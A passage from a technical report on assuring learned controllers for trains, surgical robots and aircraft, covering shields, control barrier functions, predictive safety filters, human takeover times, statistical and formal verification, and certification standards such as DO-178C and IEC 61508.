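In shielding, engineers compute a table of allowed actions in advance from a model of the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this on a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, while up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

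Software treats the task as a game against an opponent that always chooses the worst possible flows, then removes every action that could let the opponent win. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill it.

Engineers can apply the table before the policy chooses, so that it picks from a list of safe actions, or afterwards, so that the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second approach also works for a frozen policy. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that a shield applied after the choice has to stay on once training ends. In one version of their method, the policy receives the reward for the replacement action as if it had chosen that action, so training doesn't teach it which actions are unsafe.

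Tables are harder to compute for machines that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible states into a grid, simulates the machine from a few points in each cell, and records which cells it reaches. In one test, where the task is to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right moments, this method computed a shield in 19 minutes, while a method that accounts for every point in each cell took 41 hours.

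The faster shield is not proven safe, because a dangerous path could start between the sampled points. Brorholt and colleagues found an unsafe run of this kind when they used a coarser grid and only two sample points per dimension. With more points they found none in a million runs, a demanding test because the controller under the shield chose its actions at random. At 99% confidence, however, the true rate could still be as high as one unsafe run in about 217,000. Each run simulates two minutes, so this is about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ failures per hour, 14 times the highest rate that safety integrity level (SIL) 1 permits.

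### Shields that adapt to the machine

A fixed shield has to assume the weakest brakes a train might have. Feng and colleagues instead let the shield relax as the train measures its own response. In one of their models, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. If $\theta$ is at least $\theta_{min}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\varphi_{max}$, the train can count on a braking rate of

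$$\theta_{min} B - \varphi_{max}$$

Suppose $B$ is 1 m/s², and the shield starts with $\theta_{min} = 0.7$ and $\varphi_{max} = 0.1$. It must then assume braking at 0.6 m/s², at which the train needs 333 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, the assumed rate rises to 0.88 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 227 metres.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer limits the sum of these chances to a fixed total, the safety budget, and the shield stops tightening its bounds once the budget is used up. The shield must also not select the most favourable measurements, because that would make weak brakes look strong.

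Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones and with no shield in simulation. Crash counts are averages over training runs, and "return" is the total reward, so higher is better:

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield | Return: no shield | Return: adaptive shield | Return: fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
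| Train on varied routes, irregular slopes | 102.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied routes, regular slopes | 94.3 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

No shielded controller crashed in training or testing. The adaptive shield also recovered much of the performance lost under the fixed one. On the bridge task, the policy failed to learn at all with the fixed shield.

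The guarantee is weaker than the crash counts suggest. For every task but the first, the allowed probability of a safety violation was one in ten million per run. On a line with 500 trips a day, that would allow up to a 1.8% chance of a violation per year. The guarantee also holds only if the real train behaves like the model. Bounds on constants such as $\theta$ and $\varphi$ can only tighten during a run, so a shield that has measured good braking on dry rails would keep using those bounds when the train reaches wet leaves.

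For an unknown slope, Feng and colleagues let the estimate become less certain as the train moves away from where it measured the slope. This works because their model limits how quickly the slope can change. The same method could cover slippery rails if there were a similar limit for adhesion, but adhesion can drop within a few metres where a patch of leaves begins.

### Control barrier functions

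A control barrier function reduces the safety condition to a single number, $h$, which must stay positive. For a surgical instrument near an artery, $h$ can be the distance from the tip to the artery beyond a set margin. With a margin of 3 mm, a tip 8 mm from the artery has an $h$ of 5 mm. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the tip may approach at up to 10 mm/s when $h$ is 5 mm, 2 mm/s when it is 1 mm, and not at all when it is zero. A tip that always moves at the limit goes from 5 mm to 0.7 mm in one second and to 0.1 mm in two, but never reaches the margin.

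The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible. If the policy commands 15 mm/s towards the artery and 6 mm/s alongside it while $h$ is 5 mm, the filter reduces the first speed to 10 mm/s and does not change the second.

This calculation assumes that the instrument responds immediately. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, slightly longer than the arm's 85-millisecond delay in the rabbit experiments, a tip moving at 10 mm/s covers 1 mm before a new command takes effect. At 4 mm the limit is 8 mm/s, so the tip exceeds it. With $\alpha = 2$ the tip still does not cross the margin, because the filter keeps slowing it down, though later than intended.

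A larger $\alpha$ lets the instrument work faster near the artery but makes the delay dangerous. With $\alpha = 10$, the rule allows the tip to approach at 50 mm/s from 5 mm away. At that speed, the tip reaches the margin in 100 milliseconds and overshoots it by 2.5 mm before stopping. For a tip that starts at rest, the rule keeps $h$ positive only if $\alpha$ times the delay is at most about 0.37, so a delay of 100 milliseconds limits $\alpha$ to about 3.7 per second.

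A designer can also allow for the delay $\tau$ directly by using the distance that will remain when the command takes effect. The speed limit then becomes

$$v \le \frac{\alpha h}{1 + \alpha\tau}$$

or 8.3 mm/s at 5 mm and 1.7 mm/s at 1 mm. This protects a stationary artery. If breathing pushes the artery towards the tip at 10 mm/s, a gap of 1 mm closes during the delay even if the instrument is not moving.

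### A filter for surgical policies

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, apply control barrier functions to a research version of the da Vinci robot and to a simulator of it. A neural network first learns from 100 demonstrations per task how the instrument responds to commands. The filter subtracts an allowance for errors in the network's predictions. If the predicted speed could be wrong by 1 mm/s, the artery rule with $\alpha = 2$ would permit 9 mm/s at 5 mm and 1 mm/s at 1 mm. A second barrier keeps the instrument near the states in the demonstrations, where the predictions are more reliable.

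The filter works with any policy. Hu and colleagues tested it with an RL policy trained with the help of demonstrations, an imitation policy, and a conventional path follower. These are the simulated results for the two learned policies when a cylindrical no-go zone stood in the workspace, each an average over 60 runs:

| Policy and task | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Completed without collision, no filter | Completed without collision, filter |
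|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: reach needle | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| RL: retrieve gauze | 72% | 0% | 12% | 68% |
| RL: pick up needle | 98% | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| RL: move block | 57% | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Imitation: reach needle | 58% | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Imitation: retrieve gauze | 75% | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Imitation: pick up needle | 100% | 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Imitation: move block | 100% | 10% | 0% | 65% |

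With the filter, the RL policy also had no collisions with a spherical zone. With the imitation policy, the filter prevented most collisions but not all, although Hu and colleagues prove that it keeps the robot safe. The proof assumes that the model's error never exceeds a bound estimated from observed motion, so a larger error could explain the collisions.

The imitation policy also stopped being useful on some tasks. It picked up the needle in 99% of runs when collisions did not count, but did so safely in only 12% of runs with the filter. In most of the other runs, it avoided the zone but did not finish the task. The filter probably pushed it into positions that the demonstrations did not cover.

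On the real robot, the unfiltered RL policy entered the no-go zone in all 10 trials and the filtered policy in none. With only 10 trials, the filtered policy's true entry rate could be as high as 26% (95% confidence). The researchers defined the zones in advance as spheres and cylinders, so the experiment tested whether the robot avoids a known region, not whether it can find an artery.

### Predictive safety filters

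For many machines, nobody can write down a suitable $h$. A predictive safety filter, developed by Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger among others, instead searches for an escape plan in each cycle. The plan is a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, obeys every limit, and ends in a state known to be safe. The filter carries out the first command and keeps the rest.

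If the next search finds no plan, the machine follows the rest of the previous one. For a train that has just accelerated for a second, the rest of the plan might be to brake to a standstill before the end of its movement authority. The method is closely related to model predictive control (MPC), but it is designed to stay close to the policy's command rather than to drive the train well.

The search takes more computing power than checking a barrier condition, and the stored plan is valid only if disturbances stay within the range the designer assumed. But the filter can handle changing gradients or several limits at once without a separate formula for each.

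### How far the proposal holds up

All these designs are vulnerable to errors in their models. If the real tank behaves in a way that the tank shield's model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Defenders argue that a safety model can be crude as long as it is pessimistic, and that it needs to cover only the few quantities that matter for safety. This is a good argument for trains, because engineers can predict their motion from mass, gradient and braking rate. It is less convincing for soft tissue, and the Talerddig collision shows that even a railway's braking model can be too optimistic.

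A filter also needs a safe action to be available, so Feng and colleagues require a proof that at least one permitted action always exists. The proof for the surgical filter only assumes that a command satisfying both barriers is available, and there might be none when an instrument is between two moving vessels. Defenders point out that a filter can often steer around danger instead of stopping, and that designers can provide a different fallback for each phase of an operation. The system then has to recognise the phase, which the network in the rabbit experiments usually failed to do.

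Timing is easier to handle. The train rule, the tank shield and the barrier condition are all designed to act before harm is visible, because by then a filter would be too late to prevent it. Engineers can include known delays in the calculation, as with the 100 milliseconds above. They cannot do this for a delay with no upper limit, such as a network connection that may freeze for several seconds, unless the machine has a local fallback.

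Perception is the most serious weakness in surgery. If the system places an artery 4 mm farther away than it is, a barrier with a 3 mm margin will let the instrument touch it. A larger margin covers a known error, and an independent sensor such as ultrasound could catch some unknown ones. But no margin protects an artery the system has not detected. Hu and colleagues leave detecting no-go zones from camera images to future work.

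Frequent interventions can make a safe machine nearly useless, as the imitation policy's 12% shows. Defenders of filters recommend training the policy with the filter in place. In a simulation where a car follows another as closely as possible, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average cost of 6,912 for a policy trained with the filter and 11,371 for one given the filter only after training. Choosing better replacement actions for the second policy lowered its cost by only 5% and increased interventions by 29%.

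But a policy that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. Suppose a filter fails to stop one unsafe action in 1,000. If the policy proposes an unsafe action once every 1,000 hours, one gets through about every million hours, but if it proposes one every hour, one gets through about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Some of Zhao's simulated train policies needed corrections far more than once an hour.

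The proposal to leave the policy unassured therefore goes too far. Engineers do not need to prove that every action of the policy is safe, but they need to know how often it relies on the filter, and whether it does so when the filter's model is least accurate. Otherwise they have to design the filter as if the policy proposed unsafe actions all the time. ATP comes close to meeting this standard, but a surgical filter that depends on camera images does not.

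### The human as fallback

Many designs rely on a person to take over when the automatic layers reach their limits. That person has to notice the problem, work out what is happening, and act. Most experimental figures on takeover come from drivers of automated cars in simulators.

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested how quickly 26 drivers resumed control when asked to in non-urgent situations. The median time was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if the drivers had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only the median time would leave half of the drivers without enough time.

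People react faster in an emergency, but not necessarily better. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided more quickly, but their decisions were generally worse.

People also need time to regain full control after taking over. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after taking over. A train at 350 km/h covers about 440 metres in the median takeover time of 4.6 seconds, and almost 4 km in 40 seconds.

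These figures do not transfer directly to other machines. A surgeon watching the endoscope image should react sooner than a driver who is reading. But the surgeon may have to match the console handles to the position of the instruments before taking control, and a wrong movement can do damage immediately. An instrument moving at 10 mm/s without a safety filter travels 5 mm in half a second, which leaves the surgeon almost no time to react.

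The experiments also gave drivers a signal to take over. A surgical policy that cuts the wrong structure with high confidence may give no signal, so the surgeon has to spot the error. People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948, Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators who rarely control a machine lose practice, yet have to take over when the situation is unusually difficult. A more reliable policy makes this worse because people intervene less often.

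When people have less time than the ENEOS operators and are less prepared to take over than the X-62A's safety pilots, an automatic fallback has to keep the machine in a safe state long enough for a person to understand the situation. A train can brake to a standstill, which gives the driver as long as necessary to do this.

A surgical robot can give the surgeon less time to take over if a large vessel is bleeding. At a litre a minute, the patient loses about 670 millilitres in 40 seconds, and the surgeon may no longer be able to see the vessel.

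## Testing and formal verification of the closed loop

Even a policy beneath a safety filter needs testing, because engineers have to know how often it relies on the filter. They can gather evidence about the closed loop in four ways:

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | An upper limit on the failure rate in the tested conditions | Rarer failures and other conditions |
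| Rare-event simulation | An estimate of a very small failure probability in a simulator | Whether the simulator is right |
| Search for failures | An example of a failure | Whether failures exist that the search missed |
| Formal verification | No failure from any of the stated starting states, for a stated time, in a mathematical model | Whether the machine behaves like the model |

All four assume a frozen policy.

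### Counting runs without a failure

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs in a row without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

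For the eight clean runs in the pig gallbladder experiment, this gives the 31% limit on the failure rate mentioned earlier. For the three rabbit operations, the limit is 63%. For a hundred clean runs it is 3%, and for larger numbers of runs $n$ it is close to $3/n$.

If a machine runs continuously and fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $T \approx 3/\lambda$. To show a rate below one in a hundred million per hour, the upper end of the SIL 4 band, a tester needs about 300 million hours without a failure. One train running without a break would take 34,000 years, and a thousand trains would take 34 years. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

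Short's total of roughly 700 million hours for railway equipment exceeds both figures, but that equipment was already in service. A railway can collect such a record for a controller only after deciding to trust it, so the record can't inform that decision.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. If it processes ten inputs a second, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in $10^{15}$. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

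They also examined two shortcuts, both of which have close equivalents in RL. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. A team that retrains a policy after every failure has even less basis for extrapolating, because retraining can change the policy's behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

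The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million votes. If their errors are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the errors coincide, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Three policies trained from different seeds would probably also fail together. For example, if the simulator's brakes are stronger than the real train's, all three will learn to brake too late.

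Standards have not resolved this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, while another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

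The formulas also assume that test conditions match those in service and that runs are independent. A million failure-free hours in summer provide little evidence about braking on wet leaves. Runs are not independent if a surgical team tests a policy 100 times on the same plastic model.

### Rare-event simulation

If a simulator runs 10,000 times faster than real time, 1,000 computers can simulate 34,000 years of driving in a little over a day. The amount of testing is then no longer the main obstacle, but the tests measure only the simulated train's failure rate. To use that result to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred million per hour for a real train, engineers would need good reason to think that dangerous events missing from the simulator are at least that rare.

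Detailed simulators are slower, so engineers often make failures more frequent on purpose and correct for this afterwards. The method is the importance weighting described earlier for logs, applied to the surroundings instead of the controller. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a set of conditions $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the engineers use in the simulator. The estimate from $n$ runs is

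$$\hat{p}_{fail} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose rails are exceptionally slippery on one trip in 10,000, and the policy overruns its stopping point on 1% of those trips and on no others. The overall failure probability is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million trips to produce 100 overruns. If engineers make the rails slippery on half of the simulated trips, 20,000 trips produce the same number. Each overrun then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the formula again gives one in a million.

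The weights stay manageable because the engineers changed only one probability per trip. For the logs, the weights multiplied over thousands of decisions.

If rails are really that slippery on one trip in 1,000, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error. The method also speeds up the search only for failures that engineers had in mind. Suppose the policy also fails on one dry trip in 100,000 for an unrelated reason. The 10,000 dry trips in the simulation have a 90% chance of missing this failure, although it is ten times as common as the one under study.

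Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, base a certification argument on a method of this kind, which combines importance sampling with a search that uses earlier results to choose the next test conditions. Their example is a network that detects runways in camera images during landing, which is a perception component rather than a policy. In their illustrative hazard analysis, the network is allowed to miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A function whose failure would be catastrophic may fail at most once in a billion approaches. Durand and colleagues also want flight tests to validate any simulator that produces data for the argument.

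*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developers can flight-test only a small number of scripted encounters, and only ones in which the aircraft stay safely apart. Flight tests therefore cannot cover near-collisions, the situations that matter most. ACAS Xa, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, also went through nine months of operational evaluation across the United States. Such flights can show whether pilots find the alerts usable, but they are unlikely to include many near-collisions.

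### Searching for failures

Sampling spends most of its time on runs in which nothing happens. Falsification searches for a failure directly. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, the notation that Zhang and colleagues used to measure how much change a controller tolerates. Software turns the requirement into a safety margin by a few simple rules:

- For "always", the margin is the smallest value over the period.
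- For "eventually", it is the largest value over the period.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins.

If a train must stay below 80 km/h and its speed peaks at 74 km/h, the margin is 6. If it must also stop at least 5 metres before a signal and stops 7 metres before it, the margin for that requirement is 2. The combined margin is the smaller of the two, so it is also 2. An optimiser then varies the gradient, sensor errors or starting speed to try to push the combined margin below zero. The choice of units affects the result, because the search focuses on whichever requirement has the smaller margin. If distance were measured in centimetres, the stopping margin would be 200 and the search would focus on speed instead.

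A failure found in this way may be too unlikely to matter. A car can always hit another that swerves into its lane at the last moment, and no controller can prevent that. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. They use RL, but as the tester. The learner chooses the disturbances, such as what the pilots do next, and its reward is

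$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log \rho & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a bonus, $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, and $\rho$ is the likelihood of the step. The distance penalty steers the search towards near misses. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a failure, the most likely one earns the highest reward. Three events with a one-in-five chance each (one in 125 together) score higher than a single event with a chance of one in 1,000.

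Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS Xa while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The system looks up its advice in a table that its designers computed from a Markov decision process, so the controller under test was not a neural network. The testers had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. The simulator also contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the learner chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers instead of controlling each of these parts separately. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure.

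The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found 18 with a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the system told one pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. The system later reversed its advice, but the pilot's response was again delayed and came too late. In other cases, one aircraft was turning unusually fast, or a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice before following it.

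The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and in which the learner then selected unhelpful pilot behaviour, so it is not an accident rate. In a separate set of 75 million simulated encounters, ACAS Xa had a near-collision rate of about 3.6 in 10,000, compared with 4.4 for TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. These simulations showed that ACAS Xa was safer overall, but the developers learned from the search how it could still fail. For the other 82 encounters in the search, nobody knows whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed it.

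An extension of the method runs two simulators side by side and looks for disturbances that make a new controller fail but not the old one. This would be useful after retraining, when the policy's average score can improve even though it does worse in a few situations.

### Reachability

Formal verification tries to cover every run from a set of starting states, including those that no tester thought of. For a neural-network controller, the usual method is reachability analysis:

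1. Engineers choose a set of starting states, such as all speeds between 20 and 21 m/s.
2. Software calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole set.
3. It applies the equations of motion to the set of states and the range of commands, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
4. It checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe states, and repeats the calculation from the new set until the end of the horizon.

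In the second step, the software computes bounds on the network's outputs layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$ and replaces negative results with zero, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then $2a - b$ lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. The next layer starts from these bounds.

If no set ever overlaps the unsafe states, every run in the model is safe. If one does overlap, the policy may be unsafe, or the calculated set may simply be too large. This second possibility, called over-approximation, causes most of the difficulty. Take a machine with one state and the policy $u = -2x$:

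$$x' = x + 0.1u$$

Substituting the policy gives $x' = 0.8x$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the interval shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step, and its half-width after ten steps is 0.11. Naive interval arithmetic first calculates that $u$ lies between −2 and 2, then adds 0.1 times this range to the range of $x$. The half-width grows to 1.2 after one step and 6.2 after ten. This calculation treats $x$ and $u$ as independent, so it includes cases that never happen, such as the policy pushing $x$ further from zero when $x$ is 1.

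Splitting the starting set into ten equal pieces tightens the naive method's bound on the state after ten steps from 6.2 to 0.72. But the number of pieces multiplies with every extra variable, as it does when engineers compute a recoverable set. Better tools track how the command depends on the state, which is harder when a network with hundreds of neurons replaces the factor of −2.

Tight bounds can also extend the proof to an unlimited horizon, which the naive calculation cannot do here. After one step, the true interval from −0.8 to 0.8 lies inside the starting interval, so the state stays within the starting interval however long the machine runs.

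### ACAS Xu: the network and the loop

ACAS Xu, a relative of ACAS Xa for unmanned aircraft, selects one of five instructions every second: turn gently left, turn sharply left, turn gently right, turn sharply right, or continue on course. An early prototype used 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to reproduce a large look-up table in about a thousandth of the storage. Researchers have tested verification tools on these networks for years, mostly by proving properties of the networks alone. A typical property is that the network outputs a turn instruction if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

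That property covers a single decision, so proving it does not show that the turn is early enough or that the next decision will not reverse it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the whole loop. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

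The method works backwards from near-collisions. It divides all of them into about 1.27 million small sets and calculates, for each possible turn, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on these earlier states, rounded to a grid, to check whether they would have ordered that turn, and drops the states where they would not. The calculation continues until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the edge of the system's range. In the second case, the method has found a complete path to a near-collision.

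It usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying the path without the rounding also led to a near-collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other aircraft's way when the system turned it back into the other's path. In another, the system's command changed from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. Checking properties of individual decisions would not have exposed this failure.

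Bak and Tran could rule out near-collisions only for a narrower range of aircraft speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes, but it applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system.

Random testing would probably have missed that case. When the aircraft were changing their vertical separation, random simulations produced on average 0.07 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million, so about 93% of batches would have contained none. Across 100 such batches, every near-collision involved an aircraft flying at less than 350 feet per second.

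A known fault in the prototype is worth fixing, especially one as simple as a jump in an angle, even if such cases are extremely rare and the system prevents many more collisions than it causes. Those two points would be a fair argument for fitting a collision-avoidance system, since aircraft without one also collide, but a poor one for leaving the fault in place.

### The 2026 verification competition

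The best public measure of what reachability tools can do is an annual exercise called ARCH-COMP. In 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools applied to 12 problems with neural-network controllers. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. RL produced the controllers for two of the tasks, navigation and spacecraft docking, while several of the others imitate a conventional controller. These are some of the results:

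| Task | Hidden layers | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s (50 decisions) | Four tools proved it safe in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Small drone reaching its altitude | 3 of 64 | 5 s (50 decisions) | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 minutes; one could not decide |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 2 of 64 | 6 s (30 decisions) | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 minutes; one could not |
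| Same robot, RL trained on sets of states | 2 of 64 | 6 s (30 decisions) | Four tools proved it in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking, RL | 2 of 256 | 40 s (40 decisions) | Two tools tried; neither could decide |

The two robot controllers have networks of the same size, but one verification tool took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second. The second policy was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states, which made its output easier to bound. A designer who expects to verify a policy can therefore train it in a way that makes verification much easier.

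In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of states grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. One tool proved that the rule held when the starting speeds were halved. This type of rule also applies to trains, whose braking curves tie permitted speed to distance.

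Frequent decisions also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. Only one tool proved that it works, and only after the range of each of the four starting variables was cut to 40% of the original, which leaves under 3% of the original combinations. A 101-second metro trip like the one Zhou and colleagues simulated has about 505 decisions, at one every 0.2 seconds. A train policy has few inputs, which helps, but most of the problems in the competition are much shorter. Proving that a train's protective layer works for any number of cycles is probably easier than following the policy through a whole trip.

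The tools can also show that a controller is unsafe. Three of them took 2 to 7 seconds to do so for an aeroplane controller trained by imitation. In a simplified version of the ACAS X problem, the controller was safe for two of four starting climb rates if the pilot always accelerated at the middle of the permitted range, but for only one with the least favourable acceleration.

Even a correct proof depends on easily overlooked details of the model. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, which modeled the updates as continuous, found that the same controller does not meet the requirement. Delays and missed updates on a real machine could matter just as much.

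Most progress since 2025 has been in speed. One tool cut the time for a proof from 40 minutes to 14, but essentially the same problems remain unsolved.

### What remains out of reach for image-based policies

Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network more than 12,000 times as many inputs as any controller in the competition had. Networks that process such images often have millions of parameters. Durand and colleagues consider formal tools too slow for practical aerospace models of this kind and too limited in the networks they accept, so they prefer statistical estimates.

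Reachability analysis also requires a model of what the controller will observe in each state, which faster computers would not supply. In cruise control, the controller observes a distance and a few speeds. For a surgical policy, engineers would need a formula for the endoscope image at every position of the instruments and tissue, including smoke, blood and reflections. They would also need equations for how the tissue moves when an instrument pulls it. Neither exists with anything close to the accuracy a proof requires.

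Verification tools can sometimes prove a more limited property, for example that slight changes to every pixel hardly change the output. Such a proof covers some sensor noise, but it doesn't apply when a surgeon moves the light, because thousands of pixels then change together by large amounts.

A designer can divide the problem instead. Suppose one network estimates the position of an artery and a small controller steers the instrument. Engineers could then prove that the instrument stays clear of the artery whenever the estimate is accurate to within 2 mm, and test statistically how often it is. They would still have to account for errors that persist from one image to the next. The rabbit policy can't be divided this way because it turns images directly into movements, without producing a position estimate to check.

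## How software certification applies to a learned policy

Nobody can run a controller for long enough to show that it fails dangerously less than once in a hundred million hours, so standards for safety-critical software concentrate on how engineers develop it. The developer gives an assessor documents that record what the software must do, how it was designed to do that, and how other people checked the result. A learned policy fits the start and end of this process reasonably well. But in the middle, an optimiser sets thousands of parameters instead of programmers designing and writing the software, so nobody can write most of the usual documents for that stage.

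Two standards show where the process works and where it fails. DO-178C applies to software in civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions in general, and several industries have adapted it, including the railways in EN 50716. Both require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. DO-178C has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
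| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

### Hazard analysis and levels

Engineers first list the ways the machine could harm people and how severe each harm would be. This step is almost the same for a learned policy, because a train that pulls away with its doors open is equally dangerous whether a PID controller or a neural network controls it. With an RL policy, engineers also have to look for harm that builds up over a sequence of actions, as Imrie and colleagues did for their delivery vehicle.

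Engineers then allocate a safety integrity level (SIL) to each function. For a protective function that rarely has to act, the level in IEC 61508 is based on the share of demands on which the function may fail. Suppose a plant's controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, and the operator tolerates a burst vessel once in 20,000 years. The pressure-relief function may then fail on one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If a learned policy lets the pressure rise dangerously once a year instead, the relief function may fail on only one demand in 20,000, which is SIL 4. The method still works with a learned policy, but it requires an error rate that engineers seldom know before the policy enters service.

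In aviation, a policy may also be assigned an assurance level that no network can yet reach. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only at level C or below, and only if developers train it offline by supervised learning. Being a small part of a larger system also does not lower the level a network must meet.

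The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence would show compliance for at least one neural network. Collins used the small network in place of a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. It chose this function because a mistake would matter little, which put it at level D. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the case is a poor precedent for a policy that operates the controls itself.

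### Requirements and traceability

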